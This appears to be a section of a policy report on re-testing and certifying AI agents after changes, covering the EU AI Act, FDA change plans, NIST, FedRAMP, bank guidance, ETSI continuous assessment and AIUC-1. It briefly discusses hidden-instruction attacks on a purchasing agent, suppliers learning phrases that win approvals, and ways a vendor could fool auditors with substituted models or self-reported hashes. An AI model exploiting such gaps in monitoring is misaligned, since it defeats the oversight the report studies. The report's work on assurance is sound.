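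Testers' time is limited as well. If every review took two months, the middle of PwC's range, four triggered reviews would occupy a team for eight months of the year. It makes more sense to run short, partial tests after known changes and plan the full tests in advance.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar division for audits of AI developers. Periodic deep assessments would cover slow-moving matters such as governance, while event-based reviews would cover releases. The paper acknowledges that no consensus exists yet on what should trigger re-certification.

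### Combining triggers and dates

A company needs both tests triggered by changes and periodic checks, because each deals with changes that the other handles badly. It should test a known change before it goes live, at least on the claims that the change affects. It should also check the whole agent at regular intervals, based on the drift that known changes don't explain. Zhang and Esposito similarly reason that a company knows its release dates and can plan a test after each one, so only the remaining drift should determine how often it checks.

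The company can estimate that movement by comparing successive checks with no logged change between them, after allowing for sampling error and differences between reviewers. It will have very few such comparisons in the first year, and even 14 batches gave Zhang and Esposito only a loose estimate, so a new deployer has to start with a guess. Quarterly checks seem reasonable for the purchasing agent. An agent that can do more harm needs a shorter interval, because k is larger.

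If a triggered test covers the whole agent, the company can schedule the next periodic check from the date of that test. If a periodic check finds a change that no trigger caught, the company should look for the cause and, where possible, add a trigger for it.

The company must also decide what happens if nobody carries out a check. Under *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, approval evidence expires on a set date or after a material change, whichever comes first. The draft also suggests a stricter option, which automatically revokes approval after a set number of days unless someone renews it using fresh information. Missing a check is then much safer, because the company has to stop relying on the agent instead of continuing on old evidence.

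The purchasing company could add a full check on a random day each quarter to its acceptance record. If the testers haven't finished within 10 working days, a buyer approves every request until they have. If the agent passes, the finance director doesn't have to accept it again, but she still makes a fresh decision each March, or earlier if a check finds a material change. With triggers that catch 80% of changes, the agent would be untested about a tenth of the time, compared with 37% under quarterly reviews alone.

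## How laws and official rules combine dates with change triggers

The purchasing company can choose its own mix of triggers and dates, because none of the rules below would normally apply to a private company's agent for buying office supplies. But if an agent screens job applicants, advises an anaesthetist or handles a US agency's data, someone may have a legal duty to reassess it after a change. That duty often falls on the vendor rather than the organisation that relies on the agent.

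Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that supplies an AI system under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In the examples below, the provider is usually a software vendor that gets its language model from a third company, such as OpenAI. An organisation that builds an agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

### The EU AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties cover high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and the core requirements are unchanged.

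Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. For some systems, an independent "notified body" checks this and issues a certificate. Article 44 limits the certificate to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses, and the body can extend it after a re-assessment. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the vendor assesses its own system and receives no certificate, so the Act sets no date for assessing it again.

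By the earlier formula, a system that changes materially four times a year but is re-assessed only every four years would be untested 94% of the time. The Act therefore depends mainly on its rule about changes.

Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the vendor did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the vendor assessed it. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, cites the European Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a vendor doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

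### Whether a vendor can plan for a new model

Article 43(4) also allows some changes in advance. If a system keeps learning while in use, the vendor can describe the expected changes and their effects on performance in the initial assessment. Changes within those limits are not substantial modifications.

A new version from a model provider doesn't fit this exemption well, because the hiring tool hasn't learned anything in use. The vendor would have to argue under the more general wording of Article 3(23) that it had foreseen or planned the switch.

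CERRE discusses a case in which a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, and the vendor later replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. Vendors can choose how broadly to define that assessment, so they have some influence over how often it must be repeated.

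In a broad assessment written in 2027, a vendor can state that it will adopt later versions of the same model, but it can't test versions that don't exist yet. It could more credibly commit to a procedure, such as releasing a new version only if accuracy for each group of applicants stays within two percentage points of the original on a fixed set of applications. It is uncertain whether the authorities would accept this. A vendor that only promised to keep the model up to date would have planned the change without assessing it, which seems a poor reason for an exemption.

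Smaller changes can be just as hard to classify. CERRE treats three as borderline: using the same tool for all the retailer's vacancies, retraining it on the past year's applications, and lowering the score that an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. Retraining could shift the results for different demographic groups even if the new data is the same kind as the old. Lowering the required score only changes a setting that the vendor lets customers adjust, without new code or data.

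Official guidance on this was slow to arrive. In June 2026, according to CERRE, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. It had published draft guidelines on a different question, which systems count as high-risk, on 19 May. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, notes that the original deadline was in February. The Commission then extended the consultation to 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*

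CERRE wants the guidelines to list changes that do and don't count, as EU guidance on medical software already does. It also wants them to distinguish changes to the model, the surrounding system, safeguards and human oversight, much as an acceptance record does. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave the project support or input. They would benefit from predictable rules, and perhaps from lenient ones, though CERRE says the paper is independent.

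The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements, offers a more concrete test. Its definition of substantial modification closely resembles the AI Act's. According to CERRE, the test in the Commission's draft guidance is whether a software update creates new routes for attack, enables new kinds of attack, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The supplier database would clearly fail this test because it gave outsiders a new place to hide instructions. A model that judges applicants differently might pass, since the test concerns security. The Commission has also announced practical guidance for manufacturers in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

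Even a clear definition could miss changes that spread between systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software that scores patients' risk before surgery. Two other systems use the score, one to suggest doses of anaesthetic and the other to decide when to alert ward staff. The vendor recalibrates the scoring software under a plan it declared in advance, making the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but it changes what a given score means for the two systems that use it. Both may now be working with inputs that nobody tested, even though their vendors haven't changed anything.

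### What the Act requires of deployers

A deployer normally has lighter duties than the vendor. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. Public bodies and some other deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use, and update that assessment if it becomes outdated. These later duties depend on the deployer noticing something, and none requires it to test the system again on a set date.

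A deployer that changes a system can take on the vendor's duties. Suppose the retailer's HR department adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos and also starts using the tool to decide promotions. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, unless the initial assessment covered it. Under Article 25, the retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and have to carry out the new conformity assessment.

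A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without any technical change. If it uses a general-purpose assistant to build a tool that filters CVs, it becomes the provider because it has given the assistant a new purpose. The purchasing agent's current use, buying office equipment, isn't high-risk, but monitoring and evaluating workers is. If managers began using the agent's decisions to rate how well employees follow spending rules, the company might become a provider in a similar way, even though every hash in the configuration manifest still matched.

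CERRE is less certain about agents that start doing high-risk work on their own. An agent with access to a whole company's systems might start comparing job applicants because someone asked it to prepare for a meeting. Article 25 is written for cases where a person decided to change the purpose, and here perhaps nobody did. A general-purpose agent also has no initial conformity assessment to compare the change with.

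According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), operators of systems already in service when the high-risk rules start to apply come under those rules only if they later change the design significantly, though the position of public authorities is unclear. A vendor with a hiring tool on the market before December 2027 therefore has a reason to avoid large changes, but it may not be able to, because its model provider will probably retire the old version within a year or two. Whether a replacement model counts as a significant design change is likely to matter to many vendors.

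### Medical devices with pre-approved changes

The FDA has a more developed system for approving changes in advance. Its clearance of a device doesn't normally expire. For most devices that need clearance, the manufacturer must make a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to the intended use. Because the test is whether a change could have a significant effect, a manufacturer can't avoid a submission merely by predicting that a risky change will turn out well.

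In 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which became final in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

1. A description of the modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
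2. A modification protocol explains which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what results the new version must achieve, and how users will receive the update.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

Caption Guidance was an early device with such a plan. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before Congress passed the 2022 law. The software helps medical staff who aren't ultrasound specialists position a probe on a patient's chest to get usable images of the heart. As part of the authorisation, the FDA created a new category of device whose rules require a protocol for future changes. The protocol must state what size of change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and which tests and pass marks apply to smaller changes.

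For software like this, the description of modifications might include retraining on scans from more hospitals. The protocol would specify a separate set of patients for testing and the share of images that cardiologists must judge good enough for a diagnosis. The impact assessment might consider whether guidance could get worse for patients with a high body weight even if it improved on average. If the retrained software missed a pass mark, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan.

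A device built on another company's language model would be harder to fit into a plan. "Any future version from our supplier" doesn't describe a specific modification, and the FDA expects the manufacturer to be able to verify and validate each planned change. A plan to move to a named successor after it passes fixed tests seems more realistic. If the supplier changed the model but kept its name, the manufacturer would, perhaps unknowingly, have released a change without following its own protocol.

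These duties belong to the manufacturer. A hospital must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but the FDA's rules on changes don't require the hospital to retest an updated device. It can still have reasons to retest, because its patients and other software may differ from those in the manufacturer's tests.

### US federal systems

NIST's 2018 framework for federal information systems combines dates and changes more directly. An authorizing official's approval for a system to operate can have an end date. An agency with a good enough monitoring programme can instead use "ongoing authorization", in which the official reviews the system at a frequency the agency sets and whenever certain events occur. The framework is guidance, but White House budget office policy requires agencies to use it.

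Events that can trigger a review include news of a threat or vulnerability, a growing number of problems found by monitoring, a new mission, and a significant change to the system or its surroundings. The arrival of a new authorizing official can also trigger one. That makes sense if an authorisation is a named person's acceptance of risk, because the successor hasn't accepted anything yet. The purchasing company has no such trigger, so if its finance director left, her acceptance would remain in force until the next review.

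NIST defines a significant change as one that is likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Its examples include a new or upgraded application, a different way of processing personal information and a change to the security controls. An agency doesn't have to retest the whole system after such a change. It can test the controls that the change affects and reuse earlier results for the rest.

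A new model could meet this definition if, for example, it follows hidden instructions more often or sends data to a different company. But if it only makes more mistakes about which purchases comply with policy, the change might not affect security. An agency that used the security authorisation alone to decide when to re-test an agent could miss such errors.

*Statement 23* of the Australian government's standard also requires agencies to evaluate a model against the limits of its training, and the considerations include poor or degraded performance. It doesn't give an interval for this evaluation.

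FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, classifies changes in more detail. The notification rules that it introduced in 2025 have four categories:

| Category | What it covers | What the cloud vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular maintenance, such as fixing known vulnerabilities | No special notice |
| Adaptive | Occasional improvements that don't need a detailed security assessment | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
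| Transformative | Changes with substantial new security risks | Notify customers at least 30 business days before starting, and again as the work proceeds |
| Impact categorisation | Changes that alter how much harm a security failure could do | Obtain a new assessment |

FedRAMP's examples classify adding a model to an approved AI service as an adaptive change, provided that the addition doesn't expose federal data to new services. An agency could therefore learn about a new model up to two weeks after it became available. The delay matters less if the agency has to select the model by name. But if the vendor also moves an alias to the new model, the agency's agent could handle thousands of cases before the notice arrives.

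The category is reasonable from a security point of view, because the data stays in the same place under the same controls. But as with NIST's definition, a vendor can comply fully and still leave the agency with an agent that behaves differently from the one it tested. FedRAMP's traditional process also includes an annual assessment of the cloud service, which wouldn't normally cover how well each agency's agent performs.

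### Banks lose their annual review

For fifteen years, US banks based their model checks on SR 11-7, a letter issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It advised banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes.

By early 2026, some people in banking thought this approach suited agents poorly. Sharma (2026) argued in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* that the approach's methods assumed models stay the same between reviews, whereas adaptive systems can change materially without anyone formally redeveloping them. Sharma, who works on model risk at Citigroup, wanted regulators to add continuous monitoring to the existing approach. He warned that abandoning the letter could leave a regulatory gap just as banks were adopting AI in important decisions.

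On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced their earlier guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, sets no minimum interval between reviews. The timing of validation depends on a model's purpose, how often and how much it changes, and practical limits such as the available data. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old guidance applied to banks of every size, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models annually, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

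Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before using it, but can start earlier if the business need is urgent. It should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. A bank should also validate a model it buys from a vendor and monitor its results, even though the vendor may keep the code and data secret. The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices.

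A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their ordinary risk management. The regulators dropped the annual review for traditional models and gave no replacement for agents, which was close to the gap Sharma had feared. They planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

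On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what its laws called artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers ordinary software. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge risk more by the consequences of a failure and the agent's freedom to act than by technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

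The OCC's framework addresses change but creates no new duties. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists "flagging change and scope drift" among the topics that examiners may consider, and it includes reliance on outside models among the factors that affect risk. The framework has four illustrative risk tiers but doesn't assign fixed controls to them. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

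If a bank replaced the model in a payment agent, neither document would require it to validate the agent again. An examiner could still ask what the bank had tested, and without a good answer, the bank might have trouble showing that it manages its risks safely. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, cites unnamed people who say that US regulators want to know what limits banks place on agents, who approves their actions and how banks could shut them down. None of the reported questions concerns re-testing after a change.

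### Developers of the most powerful models

Laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, could help deployers indirectly. Illinois SB 315 schedules audits by date, once a year from 2028. These audits can examine whether a developer follows its safety procedures, but a developer working at OpenAI's 2026 pace would release five or six leading models between audits.

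The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses both dates and change triggers. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. For each model that could pose risks on a very large scale, a signatory writes a report explaining why those risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Possible causes include further training, access to new tools, a serious incident, or evidence that the original tests were inaccurate.

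If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The six-month limit works much like a periodic check.

These reports concern dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI. A developer could follow the code and still release a version that is worse at applying a purchasing policy. The reports also go to the EU's AI Office, so they don't necessarily give deployers advance notice.

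### Where a model provider's update falls

| Rules | Who has the main duty | Date rule | Change that matters | Approval in advance | Effect of a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Vendor, by law | Certificates last up to 4 or 5 years; most listed uses have none | Unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Changes covered by the initial assessment | New assessment if the change is substantial |
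| FDA device rules | Manufacturer, by law | No general expiry | Could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or major change of purpose | Changes in an authorised plan | New submission if significant and outside the plan |
| NIST framework | Agency, under government policy | End date, or reviews at a frequency the agency sets | Likely to affect security or privacy substantively | No general exemption | Official decides whether to review the authorisation |
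| FedRAMP | Cloud vendor, as a condition of authorisation | Annual assessment in the traditional process | Depends on the security risk | Routine changes need no notice | Possibly only a notice afterwards |
| US bank guidance | Bank, but not enforceable | None | Left to the bank's judgement | No formal procedure | Agents are outside the model guidance, but examiners may ask |
| EU code of practice | Developer that signs | Usually every 6 months for the most capable models | Materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable | No general exemption | Assessment before release |

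The AI Act and the FDA rely mostly on change triggers, while Illinois relies on dates. NIST and the EU code use both, and US bank guidance now has no firm rule of either kind for agents. The clearest rules about changes mostly apply to whoever built or sold the system, which works well when the vendor makes the change but less well when a model provider further up the chain makes it.

Under the AI Act, a model provider must keep its technical documentation up to date and make it available to the vendors that build on its model. The Act sets no notice period for new versions, but it requires the vendor of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. A vendor could use that agreement to obtain advance notice and a period in which both versions are available, if the model provider is willing to negotiate.

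If the model provider changes the model without notice, it becomes unclear who is responsible. The vendor of a hiring tool might unknowingly be selling a substantially modified system, and would have no reason to start a new assessment until its own monitoring detected a difference. A literal reading of Article 25 might even make the model provider responsible, because a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes that system's provider. That reading seems unlikely to prevail when the model provider serves thousands of customers and has never heard of the tool. Meanwhile, the retailer would still be rejecting applicants on the tool's advice, and would have a legal duty to stop only once it had reason to think something was wrong.

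## Certificates and outside audits that lapse when the system changes

The rules above often require the vendor to reassess a changed system, but its customers rarely see the evidence, and many see only a certificate. Suppose the purchasing company replaced its own agent with a vendor's product whose certificate is dated 1 March and lasts 12 months. If the vendor switched to another model in June, the certificate would look the same. The company would know the date of the assessment but not whether the assessed version was still running.

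A company that built its own agent can check whether it has changed since certification by comparing the running configuration with its manifest, but a vendor's customer usually can't see the product's instructions, model settings or routing. The problem gets worse the longer a certificate lasts, and some certificates under the EU AI Act can last five years.

### Certificates that depend on stated conditions

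*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certificates that list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. Each certificate would also define which changes are material. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review was complete.

The periodic governance assessments would happen perhaps once or twice a year, and releases, training runs and incidents would also trigger reviews. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, including the model's behaviour and configuration, and alert the auditor when something moved outside the certified range. For a vendor's purchasing agent, the annual assessment might examine who approves releases, while a program compared the agent's instructions with the certified text every hour.

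The paper argues for auditing the whole of a company that builds the most capable models, instead of a single product. A developer may run many versions of a model, and an audit of its best-known product could miss weaker safeguards on a version made for one large customer. Anyone relying on a certificate therefore needs to check that it covers the version they use.

Deciding which changes should make a certificate lapse is hard. Financial auditors can express materiality as an amount of money, but *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, such as a size of change in capability. The purchasing company can at least refer to the four claims behind its own acceptance, but a vendor's customers rely on the same product for different things. An update that makes an agent refer twice as many requests to people might suit a bank but overwhelm a company with one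 buyer. No single rule for lapsing can suit both, so customers also need to hear about changes that leave the certificate in force.

Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing. Two work for the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs the AIUC-1 certification scheme described below.

### What it would cost to audit every update

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and accept many of the developer's statements. They might conclude, for example, that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of a particular danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 but calls this a very uncertain estimate. The next level might cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels, which need continuous access, could cost several million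 dollars a year.

A developer that released six leading models a year, roughly OpenAI's pace in 2026, would pay $1.8 million to $3.6 million to have all six audited at the lightest level. Large developers could probably afford that, but time is a bigger obstacle. If each audit took six weeks and began on release day, the newest model would have no finished audit for 36 weeks of the year. A three-month audit would end after the next model had come out. Customers could avoid this gap by staying on the audited model, if the developer kept it available.

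Smaller vendors would find the cost harder to bear. A vendor with 100 customers and four material changes a year would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million, or $12,000 to $24,000 per customer. These figures are probably too high, because an audit of a narrow product should cost less than one of a frontier model, but even a tenth of that would noticeably raise the price of office software.

Auditors could reduce the cost by examining only what a change affects, as US agencies can with their security controls. If a partial audit cost a tenth as much as a full one, the developer with six releases could get one full audit and five partial ones for $450,000 to $900,000. Unnoticed changes would still go untested until the next full audit, though automated monitoring could catch some of them. Monitoring is expensive to set up but adds little cost per change.

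### How ETSI's continuous assessment works

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a procedure for automating much of this work. ETSI, one of three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises, said when it announced the specification that audits at a single point in time were no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing (ETSI, 2026).

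The party under assessment is usually the vendor. The procedure has six steps:

1. The vendor lists the requirements that apply to the system, from laws, standards, customers and its own policies.
2. It turns each requirement into something measurable, with a threshold, a method and a frequency. Interested parties review and approve this plan, and do so again after any significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.
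3. Software collects evidence such as logs, settings and samples of data, and calculates the measurements.
4. Software compares the measurements with the thresholds and lists any failures.
5. A report gives the system's status as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. If the results miss their thresholds, the earlier status must change or end.
6. The vendor corrects the failures, and the next round of measurements shows whether the corrections worked.

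Steps 3 to 6 repeat. ETSI distinguishes proactive triggers, such as a scheduled review or a system update, from reactive ones, such as falling performance, a significant shift in the data or a security anomaly. An assessment also takes place whenever the vendor deploys a new model. If the model provider changed the model under the same name, the vendor wouldn't have deployed anything, so only a scheduled review or a reactive trigger could catch the change.

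In one of ETSI's examples, an assistant that summarises customer-support tickets must not copy names, email addresses or phone numbers into its summaries or logs, and software can search for those automatically. For a purchasing agent, the vendor might run 300 attacks with hidden instructions, set the threshold for successful attacks at zero, and repeat the test every month and with each new model. Software would struggle more to judge whether the agent was right to make an exception for an employee, so a vendor that relied only on automated measurements could miss a decline in the agent's judgement.

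The same evidence can support three kinds of assurance. In a self-assessment, the vendor reviews its own report and records its own status. In a third-party assessment, the vendor gives the report and evidence to an outside body, which reaches its own conclusion. In the third kind, a certification body can issue what ETSI calls a "living certificate". The body's software would receive evidence continuously and could renew or revoke the certificate without waiting for a set date.

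In all three cases the vendor collects the evidence and draws up the plan for measuring it, although an outside assessor can check or reject the plan. If the vendor assesses itself, even a status that updates every day is only the vendor's opinion. Customers should ask who assigned the status and how recent it is.

ETSI also lets a vendor's software query its suppliers' assessment results. If the model provider offers an interface for these queries, a purchasing agent's status could change as soon as its model fails an assessment. But components that pass separately may not be safe together. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat but enables harm once it can use tools over many steps.

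The EU AI Act doesn't require this method. ETSI expects future European standards to require continuous assessment, but it has an interest in its own specification being useful.

### When the system stays the same but its surroundings change

A certificate that lapses only when the vendor changes the product can still become misleading. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *AI Impermanence*. They held 25 interviews with 26 experts (14 technical specialists from industry, eight researchers and four assessors) and grouped the answers into eight problems for assessment.

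Several of these problems involve the conditions in which a system is used. Assessors can't test a system on conditions that don't exist yet, and they may miss rare cases. One interviewee described a system that measured people's steps to detect certain illnesses. It did well in testing, but in use it failed on a patient with a rare illness that affected movement in an unfamiliar way. The developers at first suspected a faulty device.

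The paper also describes a system at the grocery delivery service Instacart that became less accurate without a new release. The system suggested replacements for out-of-stock products, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly changed how people shopped. A certificate valid until the next software change would have stayed in force despite this drop.

Brecker and colleagues recommend that assessors set a validity period for each system, based on how fast it and its surroundings change, and keep monitoring its input data and environment. They advise against a fixed period, such as three years, that ignores this pace, and against extending an assessment merely because the system has not changed substantially.

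The interviewees said assessors often have to examine the whole system after a change, because testing only the altered part doesn't reveal all the effects. Some organisations avoid systems that keep learning because they lack the time and money to reassess them, and many avoid retraining for fear of making a system worse. A vendor could likewise keep an outdated model if renewing its certificate is too expensive.

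These findings are opinions, and only four of the experts were assessors. The interviews took place between August and November 2022, before language-model agents were in wide use, and much of the discussion concerns systems that learn continuously from new data. Most of today's agents don't retrain themselves in use, but the warning about changing surroundings still applies to them because suppliers can learn which phrases get a quotation approved.

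A maximum validity period is still useful as a backstop. Customers may also find certificates harder to compare if assessors set every period individually. A scheme could combine a common maximum with a shorter period for agents whose work changes quickly.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, so it shows that a vendor has a process for handling a new model, but not that an assessor has tested that model.

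Accredited certification bodies follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, under which a certificate lasts three years. The body audits the organisation at least once a year during that time. The organisation must also tell the body without delay about changes that could affect whether its management system still meets the standard it is certified against. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 are mostly organisational, such as new owners, new sites or a wider scope of operations. A vendor that replaced a model under its usual procedure might reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

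AIUC-1 certifies a specific AI agent or product. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate lasts 12 months, and keeping it requires technical tests at least every three months. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a consulting service, adds that auditors review operational controls, such as procedures and policies, once a year. Schellman, an audit firm accredited for the scheme, says the tests involve thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. All three companies sell AI agents or certification-related services, so they have an interest in presenting the scheme favourably.

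| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | The organisation's management of AI | A specific agent or product |
| Validity | 3 years | 12 months |
| Checks in between | Audit at least once a year | Technical tests at least every 3 months |
| Duty to report changes | Changes that could affect the management system's compliance | Unclear |
| Who accredits the auditors | Accreditation bodies separate from the standard's publisher | AIUC itself |

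The quarterly AIUC-1 tests are frequent enough to be useful, but a new model can easily arrive between them. By the earlier formula, an agent with four material changes a year would run in an untested configuration 37% of the time, assuming the tests cover the whole agent and the vendor does no testing of its own between them. We can't do a similar calculation for annual ISO audits, because they may not test the agent at all.

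AIUC also updates the AIUC-1 standard every quarter to reflect new research and incidents, according to Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor. Two certified products may therefore have passed different tests, and a customer comparing them should ask which version of the standard each was tested against and when it was last tested.

The vendor also helps decide what the certificate covers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says an assessment begins by choosing which agents to include, typically starting with the riskiest. The process takes most organisations about four to eight weeks. A vendor with several agents could certify one and let customers assume the certificate covered the rest.

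### Who reports a change, and what happens if nobody does

The vendor is best placed to report a change because it usually knows first, but it also has the most to lose if the report leads to the suspension of its certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body can suspend or withdraw a certificate when an organisation seriously fails to meet the requirements, but it has to discover the failure first. If changes happen at random times, an unreported change would go unexamined for about six months on average under annual audits, and about six and a half weeks under quarterly tests.

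Auditors may also be reluctant to look hard for such changes, since the vendor usually chooses and pays them. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result might fear losing future work. It calls for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors and suggests that they draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

Under ETSI's living certificates, the vendor is liable for supplying evidence continuously and keeping it accurate, and the certification body is liable for assessing it impartially and correctly. It would make sense to treat an interruption in the evidence as a failure, so that the certificate lapses unless the vendor acts to keep it.

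Overly strict penalties would give vendors a reason to hide changes, as they would with the purchasing department's edits. If a vendor reports a change in advance, temporarily flagging the certificate is better than withdrawing it immediately. The certificate could show the date of the change, the claims it might affect and the review deadline. Withdrawal would be appropriate if the vendor concealed a change or missed the deadline.

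None of this helps a customer who never looks at the certificate again after buying the product. The customer's contract should require the vendor to report any flag, suspension or missed test the day it happens, and could let the customer end the contract if the vendor fails to do so.

### Whether the audited version is the one in use

Even an honest report can be wrong if the vendor doesn't know what is running. At the lightest level of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors rely heavily on the company's own statements. From the second level up, they would use statistical signatures of the deployed model's answers to check that it matches the model they examined. This check is much like the tests for a substituted model described earlier.

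The auditor should keep some of these test prompts secret and send them through an ordinary customer account. Otherwise, a vendor might give the auditor the certified model and other customers a cheaper one. Even if the answers match, the auditor would learn little about the agent's tools and permissions, which an outsider often can't see.

Sensiba says AIUC-1 requires an auditor to review production code, configuration and logs before issuing a certificate. This review is better evidence of what customers are using than a test of a demonstration copy, but it covers the system only as it was on the review date. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, a public entry for a sales-coaching product, describes AIUC-1 as certifying a specific system with quarterly adversarial tests. A buyer would also need details such as the model version and a configuration hash to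 check that the certified version was still running.

A vendor could publish that hash with its certificate and have the running product report its current hash to customers. Customers could then detect most accidental mismatches but not fraud, because the vendor's software would calculate the current hash and could just repeat the published one.

Stronger proof would have to come from the hardware. At the highest level of assurance, chips would provide cryptographic evidence of the software they run, and several independent teams would inspect the systems. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described this level as infeasible, but possible in late 2027 with large investments. This level seems excessive for an agent that buys monitors, but a hospital or bank might one day want it.

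For now, the purchasing company could treat an AIUC-1 certificate as partial evidence that a vendor's agent resists hidden instructions. It would still have to test the agent on its own 400 past requests, because a general certificate doesn't show how well the agent applies the company's purchasing policy. The company's acceptance record should name the certified version and the date of the last interim test. If the version changed or that test was more than three months old, a buyer would have to approve every request until the company had done its own check of the agent.
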